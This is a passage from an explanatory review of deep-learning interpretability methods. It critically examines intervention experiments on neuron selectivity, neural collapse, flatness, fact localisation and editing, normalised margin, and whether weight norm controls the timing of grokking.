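Ablation has two weaknesses as a test of selectivity. First, neurons can be redundant. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, ablating each in turn changes nothing, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. Second, the network learned its weights with the neuron present, so removing it afterwards cannot show whether a network could have learned the task without selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise both points in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* and describe two ablation studies with more complicated results.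 Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity seemed to be beneficial when they removed many units together. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, while gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

### Penalising selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity while the network was learning. They added a term to the usual loss:

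loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each value of α.

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
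|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (α = 0) | 51.6% |
| | 0.22 (α = −1) | 53.6% |
| | 0.12 (α = −3) | no significant change from α = 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (α = 0) | baseline |
| | about 0.09 | no change |
| | about 0.01 | about 2% lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α they tried. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading the same class signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron looks selective but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties lowered that maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The result therefore applies to single neurons throughout the network, but to class signals in general only in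 the earlier layers, where the penalty did more than redistribute selectivity.

A network with almost no selective neurons and nearly normal accuracy is enough to show that selectivity is unnecessary, whatever else the penalty changed. Showing that selectivity is harmful takes more evidence. Many kinds of penalty improve accuracy by limiting overfitting, which could explain the two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet. Flipping the sign of α is a partial control, since it keeps the extra term but rewards selectivity instead of penalising it. At a strength of 2, penalising selectivity gave about 6% higher accuracy than rewarding it. A better control would assign the training images to random groups and penalise selectivity for those groups, with α adjusted so that the penalty pushes on the weights equally hard. If accuracy rose just as much, lower selectivity for real classes would not be the reason.

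### Selectivity in the first epoch

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop selective neurons if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

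They ablated units at different stages of training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and intermediate layers, random ablation did more damage at every stage. But ablating selective units did more damage early in training than later, at least in two of the three groups of layers, while the effect of random ablation hardly changed. Without the random ablations, they could not have told whether networks depend more on selective units early in training or are just more easily damaged then by any ablation.

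Ranadive and colleagues next penalised selectivity in the same layers. With α = −20, a penalty from the start of training lowered final accuracy considerably, but the same penalty from epoch 1 onwards had little effect. They conclude that selective neurons are critical in the first epoch and that those in the finished network are left over from early training.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A penalty of 20 times the selectivity index is very strong. At an average selectivity of 0.35 it equals 7, about the cross-entropy of a network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). Early training is also sensitive to other disturbances, such as wrong labels, and rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did harm too, so the damage may come from any strong disturbance at that stage. A weaker penalty (α = −1) applied from the start made little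 difference. When the researchers switched off the strong penalty after a few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs, which suggests that early selectivity makes learning faster or easier but is not essential.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues for studying a network's training history. A structure in a trained network may have lost the function it once had, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never had one. A researcher who examines only the finished network can easily mistake either for a working part. Saphra thinks interventions do not fully solve this, because an edit can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, where its erratic behaviour may look meaningful.

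Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). In one of Saphra's projects, text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. This suggested that training can end in distinct kinds of solution, though one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Across checkpoints, networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some others moved to the better cluster. Saphra accepts that causal claims still need interventions.

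### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

The dispute about selectivity lasted partly because "selective neurons matter" can mean several things. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ask researchers to state claims that an experiment could refute. They also recommend replacing visual impressions with numbers, being more suspicious of a picture the more convincing it feels, and testing whether methods meant to help people understand a network actually do so. They illustrate the first recommendation by strengthening one hypothesis in steps.

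| Strength | Hypothesis | Main problem or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons | They might exist by chance or as a by-product |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | Names an intervention and a result |
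| Strong | Ablating a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to its selectivity | Predicts where the damage occurs and how large it is |

The strong version also has a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on features spread over many neurons. If that is right, removing a direction in activation space that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. Running both ablations is informative whichever hypothesis is right.

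Even the strong version has the limits of ablation. If several neurons detect curves, removing one may not change behaviour, even though the network needs curve detection. Leavitt and Morcos make this objection elsewhere in the same paper, yet they say the strong hypothesis separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. Comparing a direction with a neuron also requires controlling for how much of the layer's activity each accounts for. Removing a direction that accounts for more would probably do more harm, whatever it represents, so a fair test would include random directions with the same variance.

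### Suppressing neural collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, compare two quantities that often accompany good generalisation. One is neural collapse, the extreme form of class separation, which they measure in the last hidden layer by adding up, over all pairs of classes c and c′,

(V_c + V_c′) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where μ_c is the average activation for class c and V_c measures how widely the activations for that class are spread around it. The total is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, so a low score means strong collapse.

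The other quantity is relative flatness, which corrects the curvature of the loss for the size of the weights. For the output layer it is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ × Tr(H_s,s′)

The sum runs over all pairs of output neurons. ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the inner product of their weight vectors, and Tr(H_s,s′) adds up the matching second derivatives of the loss. A low value means a flat solution, despite the name.

Han and colleagues first tracked both quantities in a small transformer that groks modular arithmetic. The collapse score began to fall while the network was still memorising, but κ stayed high until generalisation began. They note that this timing cannot establish causation, and they then suppressed each quantity during training.

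To suppress collapse, they subtracted a multiple of the collapse score from the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so that loose clusters lowered the loss. The clusters became steadily looser, but validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images) stayed at about 78%. According to the paper's abstract, encouraging collapse did not affect generalisation either.

The experiment shows that a network can reach 78% accuracy without collapse, but 78% is low for CIFAR-10. With data augmentation and a slightly modified network, accuracy rose to 94%. The same penalty then no longer loosened the clusters, and a penalty ten times as strong made training unstable. It is therefore still unknown whether a network can reach 94% without collapse, because the intervention didn't change the amount of collapse at that accuracy.

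### Is flatness necessary?

To suppress flatness, Han and colleagues rewarded high values of κ. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell in all four cases.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Flatness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, five-way sentiment task | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, same task | 45% | 37% |

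When they removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy returned to about its ordinary level. They compare this delayed generalisation to grokking and conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, though in places they write "potentially necessary".

Their additional runs show that a sharp network can generalise well, so low sharpness is not necessary for good generalisation. With a reward a tenth as strong, the ResNet-18 stayed sharp and its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter limit on the size of the output weights in another run, κ again stayed high and accuracy reached 75%. At most, the experiments suggest that very sharp solutions do not reach the best accuracy.

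The recovery is also confounded. When Han and colleagues removed the reward from the ResNet-18, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began to lower it on a schedule, introduced weight decay and stopped normalising the activations of the last hidden layer. They made these changes to help the network leave the sharp solution, but each could improve generalisation on its own. Two further runs would help separate the effects, one that removes only the reward and one that keeps the reward but makes all the other changes.

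A further problem is what the reward acts on. Calculating κ exactly is expensive, so Han and colleagues used a simpler upper bound. For one training example it is

‖W‖² × (1 − Σ p_c²) × ‖φ‖²

where W holds the output layer's weights, φ the activations that feed into it, and p_c the predicted probability of class c. The middle factor measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and 0.9 when it spreads it evenly over ten. A network can therefore earn the reward with large weights and hesitant predictions.

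The reported values suggest that this is what happened. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the researchers fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the norm of W at 50, so the bound could not exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. It was 2,210 just before they removed the reward. On ImageNet-100, with a cap of 150 and 100 classes, the limit was 22,275 and the bound was 22,213. Both networks were close to the largest weights and the most even probabilities that the set-up allowed, although the reward used a softened version of the probabilities, so the actual predictions may have been less even. Forcing a network to give nearly even probabilities on its training examples may well damage what it learns, whether or not the solution is sharp.

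The bound can also rise when the network's function does not change. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the outputs equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then ‖W‖² is 2. Adding (0, 10) to both raises ‖W‖² to 202 and multiplies the bound by 101, although κ stays the same. To show that the reward made solutions sharper, one would have to measure either κ exactly or how fast the loss rises under perturbations.

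### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Interventions on a single network can mislead in a different way, when one experiment seems to confirm another but answers a different question. Language models can complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and in 2022 Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find the layers that hold such facts. It has three steps:

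1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activations at a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

The share that returns is

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

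In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a layer brought it back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922 = 0.54. On average, the effects were largest in the early-to-middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one of these layers. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

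In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether tracing finds the right place to edit. If it does, a fact should be easier to rewrite at the layers where its tracing effect is large. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME at nine different layers to replace each with a falsehood. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

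Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, explaining only about 2% of the remaining variance.

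The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance is the difference between that layer and the rest. Tracing also has little to predict when nearly every edit succeeds. But the same conclusion held for other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those cases the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the same kind of noise that tracing uses.

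Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact in an ordinary run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can probably override a fact held at another. A successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact, because edits at other layers succeed too. Many researchers had validated their claims about location by editing only the place they had identified. To support such a claim, they also need to edit other places and show that the edit works better at the identified one.

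### Setting the margin directly

A better-controlled intervention changes the normalised margin. A classifier's margin on a training example is its output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Scaling up the weights enlarges the margin without changing any classification, so theorists divide the margin by the product of the layers' weight norms and by the size of the input. Several theories of generalisation link large normalised margins to low test error.

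Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, control every part of the ratio that defines normalised margin. They scale all inputs to the same size, use a loss that is lowest when each training example has a chosen margin, and rescale each layer's weights to a fixed norm after every step. A network that reaches zero loss then has exactly the intended normalised margin.

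They first tried to separate margin from generalisation. They trained one network on 500 handwritten digits and a second on the same 500, with the same target margins, plus 1,000 digits with random labels. The two networks had similar normalised margins on the shared digits, but test accuracy was 81% for the first and 35% for the second. They also gave a network trained on random labels larger margins than one trained on correct labels, the reverse of the usual order. The network trained on random labels still classified new digits no better than chance.

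These cases show that a large margin is not sufficient for good generalisation. They do not rule out an effect of margin, because wrong labels can make a network generalise badly whatever its margin. To test for an effect, Farhang and colleagues trained networks with a range of margins on 1,000 correctly labelled digits. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin.

Testing a range of values is much more informative than comparing two. In the Tiny ImageNet results, accuracy was about the same with an average selectivity of 0.35 as with 0.12, so a researcher who tried only those two values would have missed the peak between them. Testing a range can also show the level at which an intervention starts to disrupt training as a whole, as the strongest penalties did in the experiments on collapse.

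Farhang and colleagues also changed the normalised margin in three ways: by varying the scale of the starting weights, by varying the target margin while letting the weights grow, and by using the full procedure with fixed norms. The three curves of test accuracy against normalised margin nearly coincided. This is good evidence that the margin itself matters, because the methods have different side effects, which would be unlikely to all distort accuracy in the same way. The same approach could help with flatness. If several unrelated ways of making a network equally sharp lowered its accuracy equally, uncertainty about the effects of any one penalty would matter less.

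They also tested an explanation for the effect. In a mathematical model of very wide networks, a small margin makes each network's predictions noisy relative to what it has learned from the data. Averaging the predictions of many small-margin networks should cancel the noise and improve accuracy as much as a larger margin would. Real networks behaved this way, a result that a theory linking only large margins to low error would not have predicted.

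### When nothing changes

If an intervention leaves behaviour unchanged, the quantity may have no effect, or the intervention may have hardly changed the quantity. The second is likely when the optimiser already pushes the quantity in the same direction. On certain problems, for example, gradient descent tends towards the largest possible normalised margin even without an explicit reward for large margins. Adding such a reward could therefore easily change nothing, even if margin were the main cause of good generalisation. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that encouraging flatness brings little benefit, although suppressing it does harm, because ordinary training may already find flat solutions.

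Researchers should therefore report how far the quantity moved and calculate how large an effect to expect. Suppose one extra unit of some quantity adds 5 percentage points of accuracy, but a reward raises the quantity by only 0.1 units because the optimiser has already pushed it close to its maximum. The expected gain is half a point. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, detecting that gain with 80% probability takes about 63 runs with the reward and 63 without. Five runs of each would probably miss it. Lowering the quantity is usually more informative, since the optimiser leaves more room in that direction. If the quantity could be reduced by one unit, accuracy would fall by 5 points, and five runs of each kind would be enough to detect the drop.

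## Worked case: does weight size control when a network generalises?

Grokking is a good case for applying these tests together because researchers have measured the weight norm, changed the training settings and intervened directly to test the claim that the norm controls when grokking happens. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues proposed that networks generalise when their weight norm is in a moderate range. A network first memorises its training data with large weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the norm enters that range, and test accuracy jumps. Because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of every weight at each step, halving the decay rate should roughly double the time this shrinking takes.

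### The effect of weight decay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured how much this setting matters. They trained a small transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with ten seeds at each strength of weight decay. They used the AdamW optimiser, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grokking |
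|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The failures at the two ends have different causes. At 5.0, weight decay overwhelms learning. At 0.01, the runs ended after 15,000 steps, although grokking took 12,700 steps even at 0.1. The squared norm had fallen by only about a fifth, and at that pace it would have needed more than 100,000 steps to fall as far as it did at 0.1. These runs cannot show whether such weak decay prevents grokking or only delays it. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two tasks at once took about 98,000 steps to grok at a weight decay of 0.1, so they too would have been classed as failures if training had stopped at 15,000. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026)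 puts the lowest weight decay that produces grokking at about 0.016, but that figure also applies only to a fixed length of training.

The useful range of weight decay also depends on other settings. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network without attention) grokked in every run with weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 and in none with 0.3 or 1.0. This range differs from the table's, but the learning rate was ten times as high, and AdamW shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. In both studies, networks grokked in every run when this fraction was 0.01% to 0.1%, and in none when it was 0.3% or more.

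A similar conversion applies to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), which reports that a transformer grokked fastest with a weight decay of 5.0 and an MLP with 0.001, a 5,000-fold difference. But the MLP's learning rate was 30 times as high, and its optimiser used momentum, which carries each gradient over into later steps and multiplies the effect of weight decay by about ten. The difference in shrinkage per step is therefore about 17-fold. Even that is uncertain, because 5.0 was the fastest of six values with only three seeds each. When Manir and Rupa ran five seeds at 5.0, the average delay was 50,800 steps, the same as they had found at 1.0.

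They also show how weight decay can confound a comparison of architectures. Transformers first seemed to take 2.18 times as long as MLPs to grok, then 1.11 times as long after a change of settings, and finally 1.90 times as long when each architecture used its supposedly best weight decay. The transformers' delays varied so much that, with only five seeds, the two architectures could still have the same average delay.

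Weight decay affects when these networks grok. But it could affect the norm and the timing through separate mechanisms, so the sweep cannot show that the norm causes the change in timing.

### Is there a critical norm?

Truong and colleagues offer a formula for the wait between memorising and generalising:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised the training data, V_post is the squared norm after it generalises, and γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step. For ten runs at a weight decay of 1.0, the formula gives an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000.

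The learning rate times the weight decay was 0.001, so weight decay alone would multiply every weight by 0.999 and the squared norm by 0.998, giving a γ of 0.002. The measured γ was 0.0014, so the norm fell more slowly than under weight decay alone, presumably because gradient updates partly offset the decay. The group instead treats 0.0014 as faster than expected and credits AdamW with the extra speed.

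A good fit also doesn't show whether smaller weights cause generalisation or follow from it. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, contrast the *Omnigrok* account with one by Varma and colleagues, in which the network first finds an efficient solution and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy. The norm would fall around the time of grokking under either account.

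If a particular norm triggers grokking, networks should grok at the same norm whatever their settings. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested this with an MLP on addition modulo 59. The norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. At a weight decay of 3, it stayed close to 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grokking changed sevenfold. But the norm was about 63 at a weight decay of 0.3 and 55 at a weight decay of 1, so there is no single critical norm even for one architecture and task.

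In some networks the norm does not fall before grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a third paper from the group, used almost the same transformer, task and optimiser as the weight-decay sweep. The weight decay was 1.0, and only 20% of the table was used for training. The norm rose, levelled off and was still high when the networks grokked, after 14,360 steps on average. In the sweep, which used 50% of the table, the squared norm fell by about 90% at the same weight decay.

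Truong and colleagues review similar exceptions reported by other researchers. Golechha (2024) found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm rose, and concluded that the norm is only a correlate of generalisation. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking by rewarding properties other than a small norm, such as sparse weights, and the norm often grew while the network generalised. They also found that depth alone can lead to grokking without explicit regularisation. Minegishi and colleagues found that sparse subnetworks generalised faster than dense networks of the same norm.

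### Softmax, squared error and the need for weight decay

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether grokking needs weight decay. The transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. But the network in the best-known run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, as did 20% of the very small networks in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026). In the 2026 study, the share that grokked rose to 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and fell to zero at 1.0.

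Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why weight decay is often necessary without appealing to a critical norm. Softmax turns a network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its logits, which changes none of its answers. With two possible answers and the correct one ahead by z, the correct answer's probability is

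1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e⁻¹⁷ to 1. When the correct answer's logit leads by 17, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, and it can stall training before the network generalises. Replacing softmax with a function that avoids the rounding error let networks grok without regularisation. Removing the part of each gradient that only scales the weights up made networks generalise quickly. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue.

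Squared error avoids the problem, because it involves no softmax and penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) mapped the outcomes of 7,560 MLPs trained with squared error on addition modulo 23. The outcomes still varied with weight decay and learning rate, which suggests that weight decay does more than prevent softmax collapse. In the paper's examples, a network whose weights shrank by 0.003% per step only memorised the training data, one at 0.028% grokked, and one at 0.18% learned the training data and then forgot it.

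Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, describes how weight decay can cause delayed generalisation under squared error. Suppose that a linear model's outputs on the training inputs depend only on a weight u, while its outputs on new inputs depend on u + v. Training quickly sets u to the right value. The training loss does not depend on v, so only weight decay shrinks it. If v starts at 5 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, it takes ln(100)/0.001 ≈ 4,600 steps to reach 0.05, long after the model has fitted its training data.

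The norm falls during the wait in this model, but it is only a proxy for v. A third weight that did not affect any output would shrink at the same rate, and could make up most of the norm without influencing generalisation. Kim's theory is exact for linear models and approximate for networks close to a solution. It does not apply to grokking without weight decay, and Kim leaves optimisers such as Adam for later work.

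### Effective learning rate

The norm also determines how much difference each training step makes. If Adam's steps have a length of 0.1, one step changes weights of norm 10 by 1% and weights of norm 20 by only 0.5%. Lyle and colleagues call this relative step size the effective learning rate. For a network whose output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by a constant, it is

- η/‖θ‖ with Adam and similar optimisers
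- η/‖θ‖² with plain gradient descent

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ the weight norm. A falling norm therefore has the same effect as a rising learning rate, and either could speed up grokking.

Lyle and colleagues rescaled the weights to their initial norm during training, so that the effective learning rate depended only on the learning rate. In a transformer with one attention block, trained on addition modulo 117, raising the learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training. The learning rates that triggered grokking also made the network's internal features change faster. A falling norm cannot explain grokking in these runs, because the norm was fixed.

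### Clamping the norm

The most direct test is the clamping experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Truong and colleagues first trained the MLP without clamping and recorded its norm at grokking, about 54.6. They then retrained it from the same starting weights with the same data split. Once the network had memorised the training data, but before it grokked, they started rescaling all its weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking over 16 seeds, for the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

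| ρ | Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm tested, so grokking does not require the norm to fall or to have a particular value. But they took much longer to grok at higher norms. Rescaling itself did not cause the delay, since networks clamped at ρ = 1.00 took about as long as those trained without clamping.

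For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the delay fits an exponential law, T ∝ e^(αρ), with α about 7.5. The law predicts a 9.5-fold increase over that range (e^(7.5 × 0.30)), close to the 9.0-fold increase in the table (13,426/1,492). The paper's headline figure of about 19-fold covers the whole range, up to 1.30. Extending the exponential that far would give 29-fold, but the growth slows near the top. For a finer sweep from 0.85 to 1.25, the paper reports a 30-fold range of delays, although its exponent implies about 21-fold. The same exponent fitted four sizes of addition table, from modulo 41 to modulo 71.

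The group originally concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because at the lowest learning rate no network at ρ = 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps. With 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 did at each learning rate.

Rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue freely changed the time to grokking by at most about 15% across values of ρ from 0.70 to 1.30. The network returns to its usual norm too quickly for a single change to have much effect. With these settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, so an excess of 30% would fall to about 11% after 1,000 steps and 4% after 2,000, while grokking takes about 4,000. A single rescaling is therefore a weak test of the norm's effect.

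### What else the clamp changes

A higher norm makes each update smaller relative to the weights, so the delay might come from a lower effective learning rate. Going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 raises the norm by a factor of 1.53, which cuts the relative size of Adam's steps by the same factor. An eightfold increase in the learning rate more than offsets this, so the network at 1.30 and 0.008 takes relative steps about five times as large as the one at 0.85 and 0.001. Yet according to the table, it needs 11 times as long to grok. Relative step size therefore cannot explain most of the delay in this MLP.

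The clamp also changes the size of the network's outputs, so the norm itself may not be the cause of the delay. The MLP multiplies its input by three weight matrices, so raising every weight by a factor of 1.53 raises the logits by a factor of roughly 1.53³ ≈ 3.6. Larger logits make the network more confident and, with the usual cross-entropy loss, bring it closer to the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues describe. One could separate the two effects by holding the norm at 1.30 and dividing the logits by 3.6. If the delay disappeared, the scale of the outputs would be responsible.

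The clamp also nearly cancels weight decay, because AdamW's decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same number and the clamp immediately undoes that. The clamped networks still grok, so in this set-up weight decay is unnecessary once something else stops the norm from growing. A network with a fixed norm cannot lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so it has to change their direction instead.

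Truong and colleagues checked whether the clamp only has the same effect as changing the regularisation. For low norms it does, since the faster grokking at ρ below 1 matches the effect of stronger weight decay. They argue that the delays at high norms are different, because no free run has a norm of 63 to 71. But this comparison used weight decays of 1 to 8, and they had earlier measured a norm of about 63 at grokking with a weight decay of 0.3. A free run at 0.3 would be the right comparison for the clamp at ρ = 1.15. If it also took about 13,400 steps, the long delay would not be specific to the clamp.

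### LayerNorm and sparse parity

LayerNorm, a standard part of transformers, standardises the activations at each position to a fixed mean and spread, so multiplying the weights just before it by ten leaves its output almost unchanged. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied much more with the amount of training data than it had in the MLP. Only the norm of the final weight matrix, which has no LayerNorm after it, was about as stable as the total norm had been in the MLP. Clamping any one group of weights changed the time to grokking by at most a factor of two.

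When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the exponential delay returned, with an exponent of about 15. The median time rose by a factor of 103, from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. With LayerNorm, the norm of most weights affects the relative step size but hardly changes the outputs, and clamping it has little effect. This contrast is further evidence that the scale of the outputs matters.

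Verma found that limiting the weight norm of a LayerNorm transformer did not affect how far its attention heads diverged after grokking. Truong and colleagues cite this as agreeing with their result, but it provides little evidence about when grokking happens.

The clamp was also less informative on sparse parity, a task where the label depends on only a few of the input bits. High norms delayed grokking there too, but only as much as weaker weight decay did. In the earlier weight decay study, the group's MLPs learned sparse parity with no delay between memorising and generalising, while their norm rose. Whether this task produces grokking therefore depends on the settings.

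### A rival explanation: spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse* proposes a different internal quantity. Take the activations just before the output layer and find the directions along which they vary. If p_k is the share of the total variance along direction k, and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly across all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. If there are four directions and the variance is split equally between two of them, the value is log 2/log 4 = 0.5. A falling value means the network's activations are becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

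Truong and colleagues saw the entropy drop before grokking in each of ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97. They say generalisation follows once the entropy falls below a threshold of 0.609. But 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A network that grokked at 0.654 while its entropy was still falling had not yet reached the threshold.

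The entropy's distance from the threshold predicted the remaining time to grokking much better than the norm did (R² of 0.51 against 0.07). But all ten runs had the same weight decay, which removed a major source of variation in the norm. The paper also gives the correlation between norm and entropy as −0.248, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.050. The interval does not contain the estimate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

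To test for causation, the researchers mixed each example's activations with another example's throughout training, in proportions of 90% and 10%. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs. Of these, 28 grokked, on average about 8,300 steps later than normal. A difference in norm therefore cannot explain the delay, though the norm may still matter when it varies.

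It is less clear that entropy explains the delay. Mixing in activations from an unrelated example multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The shares p_k stay the same, so mixing can change the entropy only indirectly, by changing what the network learns. Mixing also makes the task harder, because each example's activations now include some from an example with a different answer. Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, networks can grok without crossing it, since all ten in the first experiment still grokked.

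The researchers call this evidence "interventional" rather than "causal", the word used in earlier versions of the paper, because they did not rule out side effects of mixing. Mixing might alter how gradients flow through the network, Adam's running estimates of gradient size, or the behaviour of attention. In their view, a fully causal claim would need randomised changes to the entropy while controlling everything else in training that could affect the result.

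The clamping paper, which has the same lead author, says that the norm "causally controls" the timing of grokking. Its intervention is stronger because it sets the norm exactly and tests many values, but it also has side effects on the logits and the relative step size. By the entropy paper's standard, the experiment shows that clamping changes the timing, but not which effect of clamping is responsible.

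The entropy paper also reports an MLP that did not grok within 80,000 steps on addition modulo 41, even though its entropy fell to 0.15, so low entropy is not sufficient for grokking. The researchers suggest that MLPs lack a bias that helps transformers find the right features, but in the clamping study every MLP grokked at modulo 41. The training settings are a more likely explanation than the architecture.

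### Where each conclusion holds

All the experiments with a controlled norm, step size or entropy used small networks, mostly on modular addition.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay strongly affects whether and when networks grok | Transformers and MLPs on modular arithmetic, with cross-entropy or squared error | The useful range depends on the learning rate, momentum and architecture; some networks grok without it |
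| Holding the norm high delays grokking | MLP and one-layer attention model without LayerNorm, on modular addition | Weak with LayerNorm; on sparse parity, no different from weaker weight decay |
| Softmax collapse can stop a network from grokking | Networks trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation | Cannot occur with squared error |
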